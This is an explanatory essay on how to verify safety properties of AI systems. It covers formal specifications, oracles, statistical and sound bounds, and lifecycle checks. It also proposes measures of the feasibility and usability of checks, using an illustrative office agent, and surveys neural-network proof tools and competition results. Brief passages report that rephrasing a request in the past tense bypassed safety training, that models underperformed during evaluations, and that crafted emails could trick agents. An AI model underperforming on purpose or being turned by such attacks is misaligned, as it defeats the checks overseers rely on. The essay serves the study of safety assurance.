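# Verifying the safety of an AI system across its lifecycle: measures of feasibility and usability

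## What it means to verify a safety property of an AI system

Verifying an AI system means checking that it meets an exact written requirement, for example that it never issues a payment above a limit, or that it gives dangerous instructions less than once in a million requests. Engineers have long checked aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems this way. Systems that run on neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes down the rules they follow. Checks can be made at any point in a system's life, from the choice of training data to updates after release, and some establish far more than others.

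### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output for any given input. To train the network, developers run examples through it, measure how wrong the outputs are with a formula called the loss function, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. They repeat this for billions or trillions of examples. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, spends most of its training predicting the next word of a text. A second round of training, often with human feedback, turns it into something people want to use.

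Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers. General-purpose models contain billions or trillions of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. An inspector can check whether a payroll program can pay somebody twice by reading the lines that issue payments. A language model has no such lines, because what it has learned about any one subject is spread across many neurons. Researchers can look inside a model with interpretability techniques, but these require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large network to find the gaps in what it learned.

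Good results in training don't show that a system is safe either. The loss rarely reaches zero, and a network with zero loss on its training examples can still go wrong on new ones. The National Academies point out that statistical guarantees about new data rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. The loss also measures partly the wrong thing, because predicting the next word is a different aim from being a careful assistant, though the two overlap.

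### One rule for an office agent

Suppose a company gives its staff an office agent, a language model with software that lets it read mail, open company files and send messages. The company's one firm rule is that the agent must never send a confidential file outside the company.

That rule is a safety property, a statement about a system's behaviour that is true or false. Other safety properties involve a probability, such as the rate of harmful answers. The rule is much narrower than the claim that "the agent is safe". For the National Academies, safety means that risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, stays below a level that society tolerates. No single check can establish that, but people can hope to check a single property.

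Somebody first has to turn the rule into a specification, its exact written form. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a safety property as a formula φ in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or before something else. The task of verification is to find out whether π ⊨ φ, which reads "the plan satisfies φ". For the office agent, φ might be:

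*always* [ send(f, r) *and* confidential(f) → internal(r) ]

In words: at every step, if the agent sends file f to recipient r, and f is confidential, then r is inside the company.

The protection φ provides depends on how the company defines those terms. It might count a file as confidential if the file carries a label in the document store, and a recipient as internal if the address ends in the company's domain. Under these definitions, the agent could paste the contents of a labelled file into an email to an outsider without violating φ, because it hasn't sent the file itself. It could also send out a confidential file that nobody remembered to label.

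These are problems of validation, which is checking that the specification captures what people need. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 scientists and officials, repeats the traditional distinction between validation ("did I build the right system?") and verification ("did I build the system right?"). A system can be fully verified against a bad specification. In their review, Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck of the whole process. When language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language on one benchmark, most of the translations were well-formed, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent kept the meaning. The exact figures deserve little weight, since they come from a single benchmark and the reviewers give most of their main claims their lowest grade of certainty. The danger is still plausible,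 because a manager who doesn't read formulas can't tell a wrong one from a right one.

Some properties cannot be worded exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI with quantitative guarantees, gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for "harmful" may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in. One remedy in the paper is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its learned part. This helps with the office agent because the company can write down which messages may leave its mail server, even though nobody can define what it would mean for the network's weights to respect confidentiality.

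### Oracles, verdicts and scope

Testing needs an oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output breaks the specification. For labelled files, the oracle can be a short script that compares outgoing attachments with the list of labelled files. For a pasted or paraphrased secret, it is a person or a second language model reading each message, and both make mistakes. If the oracle misses one leak in ten, the measured leak rate is a tenth too low, however many tests the company runs.

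*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes three possible results from a tool that tries to prove a property of a network: the property holds, something violates it, or the answer is unknown. A method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Definitions vary slightly. The 2019 survey treats false alarms as a form of incompleteness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound tool's counterexamples to be genuine.

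Two crude checkers for the office agent show the difference. The first approves a plan only if it sends no attachments to outside addresses, and otherwise returns "unknown". It is sound for the rule about labelled files, but impractical because it cannot approve sending even a harmless attachment to an outside address. The second approves any plan whose attachments lack the word "confidential". It is unsound because a labelled file need not contain that word.

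Verification tools often risk false alarms on purpose. They compute a region that contains every output the network can produce, along with some it can't, because this region is easier to calculate than the exact set. If the whole region is safe, so is the network. If part of it is unsafe, the network may have a fault, or the unsafe part may contain only outputs the network can't produce. For agents, Dantas and colleagues found no single approach that is sound and complete, scales to large systems, stays true to the meaning of the requirement, and leaves the agent useful.

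Every verdict also has a scope: the inputs, model version, surroundings and period for which it holds. People often forget the surroundings. A verifier may analyse the theoretical network, while the company runs a deployed version on particular hardware and numerical software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network whose deployed version flips its answers in an adversarial environment, which the analysis of the theoretical network does not cover. The office agent's surroundings can change in a more ordinary way, such as when the IT department connects a new chat tool in June, after testers finished in March with email only.

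### A property for each stage of the lifecycle

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring and updates after release. It notes that the stages overlap and that different companies may carry them out. There is something specific to check in each part of the lifecycle.

| Stage | A checkable property | What the checker needs |
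|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The training data contains no banned material, such as the company's own confidential files | The data, and a definition of "banned" that covers near-copies |
| Training | The declared training run is the one the developer performed | Records of the run, ideally with attestation, a cryptographic or hardware-backed record of what ran |
| Pre-release testing | Harmful answers occur below a stated rate | The model, realistic requests and an oracle |
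| Deployment | The model that is running is the one that testers examined | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and a record of the software around them |
| Updating | The property still holds after the update | A fresh round of checks, or an argument that the change cannot matter |

Retirement adds a humble one, that the old agent's passwords no longer open anything.

Only the rate of harmful answers and whether that rate holds after an update concern the system's behaviour. The entries for data, training and deployment concern provenance, which matters because a test result is of little use if nobody can tell which model it belongs to. A developer could pass every test with one model and serve customers another, whether through carelessness or fraud.

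Who can do the checking also varies widely, which the table does not show. Checking whether a dataset contains a given file is among the simplest checks, but outsiders often cannot do it because companies usually limit what they disclose about training data, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets. Outsiders also cannot confirm a leading developer's training run by repeating it, because the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Updates are the most tedious case, because developers often fine-tune a model continually after release, and each change raises the question of whether the old evidence still applies.

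### From one passed test to a proof

There is no agreed scale for ranking evidence of safety by its strength. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) groups methods for verifying bias by whether they support claims about a model's mechanism or about its reliability in real settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks audits by access and duration. Its second level takes months and requires partial access to the system's internals. Its fourth and highest level involves continuous, "treaty-grade" verification that could detect active deception. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks by the kind of guarantee, in eleven levels from no guarantee to a proof concise enough for humans to read and check. This last ranking is the most useful for judging what a check establishes, and it can be condensed to a few levels without losing much.

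**A single passed test** is the weakest evidence for a safety property. Suppose a tester tells the office agent to mail a labelled file to a rival firm, and the agent declines. If the oracle is correct, this shows that the agent declined once, but not that it would decline the same request again, because language models can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

The next method is to run **many tests and search deliberately** for failures. Testers can use a standard set of requests, fill templates at random, or run an automated tool that adapts its attacks to the agent's responses. Treating a clean result as evidence of safety assumes that the search covered the cases where failures occur. This assumption has often been wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training,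 and experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations.

**A statistical bound** gives an upper limit on the failure rate when tests find no failures. If testers draw 3,000 requests at random from real use and see no leak, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below about one in a thousand. This assumes that the draws are independent, future use resembles past use, the model stays the same and the oracle correctly identifies leaks. The bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks, such as an outsider's email designed to trick the agent, because these are not random draws from real use. "95 percent confidence" means that the procedure may give a wrong bound up to one time in twenty.

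**A sound bound or a proof** removes that last allowance. With a sound bound, the true probability of failure never exceeds the stated value, and a proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the value is zero. The best-known example for neural networks is adversarial robustness. The National Academies reproduce a picture of a school bus that an image classifier labels an ostrich after a change too small for people to see. A proof of robustness rules this out around a chosen picture c, in the form that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes:

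for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(c))

Here f is the network and ε is the largest change allowed. The statement covers every altered picture within that distance, which is far more than anyone could test. It does not cover pictures further away or establish whether the network labelled c correctly.

A proof about behaviour in the world also needs a world model, a mathematical description of what the system's outputs bring about. For the office agent, this would include how the mail server treats forwarding rules and shared links. Even if the proof contains no errors, an imperfect world model weakens its guarantee. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε′ at each of n steps, a property proved relative to it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε′)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent when ε′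 is one in ten thousand and about 37 percent when ε′ is one in a thousand.

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model adequately. The paper replies that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right, though an explicit assumption can still be false. The paper also argues, less convincingly, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible because an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to plan reliably. That may be true, but people may not be able to audit a model that works inside an AI, and the paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict wherever the model has to describe human beings.

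Stronger evidence is therefore not always more useful. A proof that covers only labelled attachments may protect the company less than a rough statistical estimate that also covers pasted text.

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, sit on the lower rungs. As of mid-2026, methods that put firm quantitative limits on a system's behaviour are neither common nor practical for them, although research continues, including on proofs about the code that AI writes and the software that contains the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on a standard image-recognition test, while engineers following safety standards can aim for failure rates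 below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The two rates measure somewhat different things, but they differ by a factor of roughly 50 million. How close a method is to being practical also depends on what it costs and who can use it, and both need separate measures.

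## How feasibility and usability can be measured

A check is feasible if somebody can carry it out on a given system, at a given strength, with the resources they have. It is usable if the people who need it can state the property, run the check, understand the verdict and act on it. For example, a proof that takes a specialist three weeks and ends in a page of inequalities may be feasible but of little use to the manager who has to decide whether to switch on the office agent. There seems to be no agreed standard for measuring either quality in AI verification, but many of the methods such a standard would need already exist in tool testing, statistics and ergonomics.

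### Measures of feasibility

Whether confidentiality can be verified depends on the system and the strength of evidence required. The record of a check therefore starts with the system's size, in weights, and its type, such as image classifier, language model or agent. Size alone is misleading because an image classifier typically takes pictures of one fixed size and picks from a short list of labels, while a language model of the same size can produce more possible answers than anyone could list. For an agent, the number of tools and steps also matters. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ possible plans, however small the agent's network is.

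Because a proof tool can answer "unknown", it matters what share of cases it settles within a time limit T. That share is

s(T) = (cases proved + cases refuted) / all cases attempted

in percent, on stated hardware. If a tool attempts 200 cases with ten minutes for each, proves 120, refutes 30 and gives up on 50, then s(10 min) is 75 percent. Competitions between verification tools keep score in a similar way. The figure depends heavily on which cases people choose. It can also be low for a complete method, which may need longer than anybody will wait.

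When the result is a range for a probability, its precision can be measured by the width of the range, U − L, in percentage points, where U is the upper limit and L the lower. A leak rate between 0.2 and 0.5 percent has a width of 0.3 points. If a method gives only an upper limit, L is zero and the width is U. A range can be narrow even when the rate is disastrously high, as with a leak rate between 40 and 41 percent, so it also helps to divide U by r, the highest rate the company will accept. A ratio of 1 or less means that the evidence meets the requirement. Ratios also suit rare failures better, because limits of one in a thousand and one in a million differ by less than 0.1 points but by a factor of a thousand.

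A check can be wrong in two ways, and each error rate needs its own denominator. The false-pass rate is the share of real violations that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For a sound method the false-pass rate is zero by definition, though a bug in the tool can still let a violation through. For other methods, engineers have to measure it, usually by planting faults. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which engineers planted faults in a robot for collecting space debris, and monitors running alongside the robot could detect them. In the same experiments, some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of physical hardware, so a false-pass rate measured in a simulator may be too low.

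The effort of verification can be measured in chip-hours of computation on named hardware and person-hours of expert work, which don't convert neatly into each other. The expert hours should include wording the property, building any world model and sorting out unclear results. Because much of the work happens only once, the average effort per property depends on how many properties are checked. If a model of the mail server takes F hours to build and each property then takes m hours, n properties take an average of F/n + m hours each. With F = 100 and m = 5, a single property takes 105 hours, while 20 properties take an average of 10 hours each.

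Access can be recorded as a list of what the checker needs, which may be outputs, weights, training records, or some combination. These don't form a single scale from less access to more, since an auditor might see a developer's training logs without seeing the weights. Access often determines who can do the check. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually sees only its outputs, so a proof that needs the weights is infeasible for that customer, even if it is cheap and quick.

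### Measures of usability

The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) is the usual starting point for usability. It defines usability as how far particular users, in particular circumstances, can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources spent, typically time, human effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is how well the users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

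Under this definition, a product's usability depends on who is using it. ISO gives the example of a program for advanced statistics, which is highly usable for experienced statisticians and much less so for students on a first-year course. A verdict such as "below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence" is likewise more usable for some readers than for others. The definition of a user also includes people who work with a system's output and people who maintain it. For the office agent's check, the users are the engineer who runs it, the manager who reads the result and whoever maintains the test mail server.

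The three components of usability in ISO 9241-11 can be applied to each job that a check creates, although the standard prescribes no evaluation method and does not cover verification.

| Job | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Percent of sample behaviours sorted as the owner intended; percent of requirements covered | Person-hours per accepted specification | Owner's rating of how well it matches what they meant |
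| Running the check | Percent of intended users who finish a valid run unaided | Person-hours per valid run | Runner's rating of the effort |
| Reading the result | Percent of readers who can state what the result covers and leaves out | Minutes to a correct reading | Reader's stated confidence |

A manager can test a specification without reading a formula. The manager sorts 20 sample messages into allowed and forbidden, an engineer runs the formula on the same messages, and if 17 verdicts match, the formula's accuracy is 85 percent. The translation benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues used a similar measure of accuracy, and at most about a third of the formulas kept their meaning. Completeness needs a separate measure, because ten perfect formulas are not enough if the company has 30 requirements. For the debris robot, engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of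 English with a fixed logical meaning, which at least lets the people responsible for a requirement read its formal version.

ISO notes that users can be satisfied without being effective, which is about the worst outcome for someone reading a safety verdict. A confidence rating is therefore worth collecting only alongside a test of whether the reader understood the verdict correctly, because the useful figure is the share of readers who are both confident and wrong.

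Some burdens show up only once a check is in regular use, and false alarms are the most familiar. Suppose the office agent sends 10,000 messages to outsiders, ten of which leak something. A filter that catches nine of the ten and flags 5 percent of the harmless messages gives staff about 500 false alarms, or roughly 55 for each leak it catches. People who read 55 harmless messages in a row may stop reading carefully, even though a 5 percent false-alarm rate sounds tolerable. Evaluators should therefore report the number of false alarms per real one, and per working day, alongside the rate.

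Time to a decision is the number of hours or working days between the delivery of a result and the choice to release, restrict or withhold the system. It includes the time the manager spends asking the analyst what the result means. A shorter time isn't always better, because a manager can decide quickly by approving everything.

Agreement between assessors matters wherever people act as the oracle, and raw percentages overstate it. Suppose two assessors each flag ten of 100 messages as leaks, but only five of these are the same messages. They agree on 90 messages in all. Yet two people who each flagged a tenth of the messages at random would agree on 82 percent by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

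κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Capability loss is the useful performance a system loses when people build or constrain it to make a property verifiable. The natural unit is percentage points of success on the same tasks before and after the change. If the office agent completes 82 percent of its tasks, but 76 percent once the company lets it attach files only from an approved folder, the loss is six points. It affects the agent's users, who may never see the proof that the restriction made possible.

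Re-verification effort is the person-hours and chip-hours needed to restore the evidence after a change. If the original check takes C₀ and each of k updates a year takes Cᵣ, the first year takes C₀ + kCᵣ, and kCᵣ can easily exceed C₀ when updates are frequent. It can also be hard to tell when a new check is due. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC report on functional safety, a system that keeps learning drifts further and further from the behaviour that engineers tested, which undermines their verification.

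### What existing schemes leave unmeasured

ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 25059, is the closest thing to an official list of qualities for AI systems. It is a quality model, a structured vocabulary for specifying requirements and looking for gaps in them. The draft second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), has nine main characteristics, including reliability, security and safety, each divided into narrower ones. National bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026, and CEN, the European standards committee, lists July 2027 as the publication date.

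Testability is the closest of those finer divisions to feasibility, and the draft takes it unchanged from the model for ordinary software. Other entries are hard to quantify. For example, CEN defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its level of correctness "under any circumstances", but no finite set of tests can cover all circumstances.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) points out that users of the published edition must still supply their own metrics and thresholds. Earlier researchers had proposed a metric called functional accuracy, which compares a system's success rate on a requirement with a preset threshold. It does not account for variability in performance or uncertainty in the measured rate. Agents that pass 19 of 20 tests and 1,900 of 2,000 tests both reach a 95 percent threshold, but the smaller sample is compatible with a true success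 rate of about 75 percent.

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) addresses another gap: testers concentrate on a model's performance and neglect the surrounding system's requirements, such as throughput and modest use of resources. Survey participants agreed that the proposed quality model was relevant and valuable, but their agreement doesn't show that testers who use it find more faults.

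*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) starts from the law instead, breaking the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, meaning a safeguard in how an organisation works, or a test of how the system behaves, and each has one or more targets. The activity types and targets form a grid.

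| Target | Example of a control | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Replacing personal identities with pseudonyms | Looking for groups missing from a dataset |
| Model | Keeping standard documentation of the model | Comparing its confidence scores with its performance |
| Processes | Assigning responsibility for each stage | Stress testing with extreme loads |
| Final product | Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Watching for anomalies after release |

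The grid shows where there are gaps, and both lawyers and engineers can read it, but it is much weaker on measurement. Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests, and only four of the tests include the model as a target. Some of the tests only confirm that someone else has done testing. For red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor checks whether anyone has done it but doesn't need the number of attacks, their success rate or their cost, so an assessor could complete the whole grid for the office agent without learning how often the agent leaks information.

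The worked example has a similar weakness. It concerns software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer, and it mixes steps engineers had taken, such as stress tests under heavy simulated traffic, with steps they should take, such as providing a fallback mode. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, which is reasonable for a tool meant to coordinate different professions. A company can use the mapping to identify what to examine, but must still decide what result would be good enough.

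Maghool and Ceravolo come closer to grading the evidence itself. They borrow the idea from medicine, where doctors rank a study by its design. They turn their distinction between mechanism and real-world reliability into two scales, called internal and external validity.

| Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|
| I1: metrics on a dataset, such as accuracy | E1: simulated or synthetic tests |
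| I2: consistency between data, model and objectives | E2: public benchmarks |
| I3: formal proofs and analysis of structure | E3: trials in realistic settings |
| I4: combined evidence on performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty | E4: tests that link internal mechanisms to outcomes |
| | E5: continuous monitoring in real use |

They estimate that traditional AI systems typically reach about I3 and E2, while generative systems often reach I2 and E3. They call the scheme a first attempt, and it has some unresolved problems, including a reference to a level I5 that the scale doesn't contain.

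The larger difficulty is that the levels grade the kind of method used, regardless of the result. A proof that the office agent never sends an empty message would be graded I3, while a careful measurement of its leak rate might be graded only I1. Level E5 includes a measure with a proper unit, the mean time between failures, but a system that fails hourly can reach E5 as easily as one that fails once a decade. The scale was built for bias, and its levels include neither costs nor a test of whether anyone understands the evidence.

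### A record for the office agent

The missing figures can fit on one page, as in the example record below, where every number is invented. The property being tested is that the agent never sends the contents of a confidential file to an outsider, whether attached or pasted. Testers draw 3,000 requests at random from real use and run the agent on a copy of the company's mail system. A second language model serves as the first-pass oracle. People read every case that it flags or can't settle, and they find no leaks.

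| Entry | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| System | Language model agent with 70 billion weights, 2 tools and at most 20 steps |
| Scope | March version, email and files only, ordinary requests, no deliberate attacks |
| Access | Outputs, plus a copy of the mail and file systems |
| Cases settled | 98 percent by the oracle within 10 seconds each; people settled the other 60 |
| False-pass rate | 10 percent (the oracle cleared 20 of 200 planted leaks) |
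| False-alarm rate | 1.5 percent (45 of 3,000 cases) |
| Upper limit on the leak rate, U | 0.11 percent at 95 percent confidence, allowing for false passes |
| Highest acceptable rate, r | 0.10 percent, so U/r = 1.1 |
| Computation | 40 chip-hours |
| Expert time | 60 person-hours: 12 on the specification, 30 on the test set-up, 7 reading cases, 11 on analysis |
| Writing the specification | 17 of 20 sample messages sorted as the manager intended |
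| Running the check | 4 of 5 staff testers finished a valid run unaided |
| Reading the result | 6 of 10 managers knew that it excludes deliberate attacks; 8 of 10 felt confident |
| Time to a decision | 2 working days |
| Agreement between assessors | κ = 0.44 on a sample of 100 messages |
| Capability cost | 0 points, since the test leaves the agent as it was |
| Re-verification cost | 18 person-hours and 40 chip-hours per update |

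Each entry can change the conclusion drawn from the others. With a perfect oracle, 3,000 clean requests would put the upper limit just under the acceptable rate of 0.10 percent, and the agent would pass. Because the oracle misses a tenth of leaks, the limit rises to 0.11 percent and the agent narrowly fails. If nobody had read the 60 unsettled cases, all of them might have been leaks, which would be 2 percent of the total, or 20 times the acceptable rate.

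The low kappa is more worrying than the narrow failure. If two assessors can't agree on what counts as a leak, their judgments of doubtful cases aren't very reliable, and the company should probably rewrite its definition before it pays for more tests. At least two of the ten managers were confident and wrong about attacks. An update takes only 18 person-hours because the specification and test set-up carry over, but monthly updates would take 216 person-hours a year, more than three times as many as the original check.

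Most of the calculations here use established measures, including confidence limits, rates of false passes and false alarms, kappa, processor time and ISO's triad. People who compare proof tools also routinely count the cases settled within a time limit. Other parts are proposals: applying the triad separately to writing, running and reading, the three-part list of access, the ratio U/r as a standard entry, expert hours per property, and the units for capability cost and re-verification cost. It is not yet known whether companies that keep such a record make better decisions.

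### The trouble with a single score

A buyer comparing several checks would rather have one number for each, but averaging a check's scores can favour proofs of trivial properties. Suppose a reviewer scores each check out of 100 for the tightness of its bound, the share of cases settled and how few resources the check needs. The leak test above might get 40, 98 and 30, an average of 56. A proof that the agent never sends a message with an empty address field might get 100, 100 and 95, an average of 98, even though the mail server would reject such a message anyway.

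Adding a mark for importance doesn't necessarily fix this. If the empty-address test gets 5 for importance and the leak test gets 95, and all four marks are weighted equally, their averages become 75 and 66. With a weighted average, the leak test ranks higher only if importance gets more than about 32 percent of the total weight. Multiplying the original averages by importance would put it ahead. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of formula, which the final score doesn't show.

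Some entries don't belong on a scale from bad to good; access, for example, is a list. CEN similarly notes that more functional adaptability, a system's ability to learn from new data and past results, generally helps but makes unhelpful outcomes more likely in some systems. ISO holds that usability has no single intrinsic measure because it depends on the users and their goals.

The company must eventually say yes or no, so it will combine the figures somehow. This is the best argument for a combined score, but the company can instead list the properties that matter, set a minimum for each measure, and then compare costs only among checks that meet the minimums. The proof about empty addresses would be excluded at the first step, because nobody would list that property. The leak test would be considered, but it misses its limit by about 0.01 of a percentage point. About 330 more requests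 without a leak would bring it within the limit.

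## Mathematical proofs about trained neural networks

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, even when the set is infinite. For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of allowed outputs, a proof tool tries to establish that

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

or to find an x in X that breaks the rule, which is called a counterexample. Most of the networks that people have verified this way classify images, steer machines or do other narrow jobs, and they are tiny next to a modern language model.

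### Bounding all the outputs at once

Take a network with one input x, anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but doesn't help, because 2 is more than 1.5. The calculation treats the two terms as unrelated, even though x and −x can't both be positive.

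Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. Either way y is at most 1, and the two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

Bound propagation calculates ranges layer by layer. The best current tools use branch and bound, which combines bound propagation with splitting. The tool bounds the output over the whole input set and stops if the bound is tight enough to prove the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem into pieces and repeats the process on each.

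Better bounds mean fewer pieces. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x's cancel, so the proof needs no split. The tool α,β-CROWN uses lines like these. For lower limits, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above ReLU(z), but some slopes give tighter limits than others. In the example, slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1, while two equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which it searches for automatically. The β refers to extra numbers used to include the effect of each split in the bounds.

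Other tools enclose the network's reachable set, the values it can produce at a given layer, in a simple geometric shape. As x ranges from −1 to 1, for example, the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) traces an L made of two line segments, which is the reachable set at that layer. Interval arithmetic encloses the L in a square, whose far corner gives a bound of 2 on the sum of the pair, too loose to be useful. The smallest triangle around the L gives a bound of 1. Tools such as CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which generalize boxes by allowing more sides and slanted ones, and check whether the enclosure overlaps any forbidden region.

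### Why the worst case is hard

A verifier may need to split the problem into two cases at every ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative, so k such ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases. A network with 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of these cases, but no known method always does.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many scheduling and logic problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

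One of the test sets that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* makes the link concrete. SAT ReLU consists of logic puzzles disguised as networks. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent this with an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true) for each variable. One neuron per clause computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable compute

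ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − ½)

which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input makes all these quantities zero at once amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how long a particular network will take to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools settled all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### What the tools can settle

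The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared proof tools every year since 2020. Organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict of "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers scale the points so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

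The steep penalty discourages guessing, because a tool that guesses "holds" gains on average only if it is right more than 93.75 percent of the time (150/160). This calculation makes the important assumption that somebody catches the wrong guesses.

The 2025 competition had seven tools and 16 main benchmarks, for a maximum score of 1,600. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 edition, held in Lisbon in July, which had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400. The table lists every tool from 2025 and two newcomers. "Settled" means correctly proved or refuted, as far as the organisers could tell.

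| Tool | 2025 score | Settled in 2025, of 2,699 | 2026 score | Settled in 2026, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
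| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

The best tool settled 95 percent of cases in 2025 and 94 percent in 2026, when the main track included several harder benchmarks. These rates are impressive, but I would not expect a tool to settle 94 percent of cases on a network picked at random from industry.

Almost a third of the 2026 cases come from a single benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar trained numbers). The tool builders vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24.

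The computation required is modest. The time limits for the whole 2026 main track add up to 132 hours on a machine with at most one mid-range graphics processor. Progress on older problems has also been fast. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots on turns to avoid collisions, once took verifiers from seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN needed 2.4 seconds for the first case.

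Expert labour is harder to judge because the competition doesn't record it. Teams choose their tools' settings, and some tune them for each benchmark, so an ordinary engineer would probably do worse. SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much worse. Its author combined a standard search for counterexamples with basic bound propagation to show what a non-expert could manage. It settled 46 percent of the cases, including 149 of 150 on a malware benchmark, but made 14 errors on the logic puzzles.

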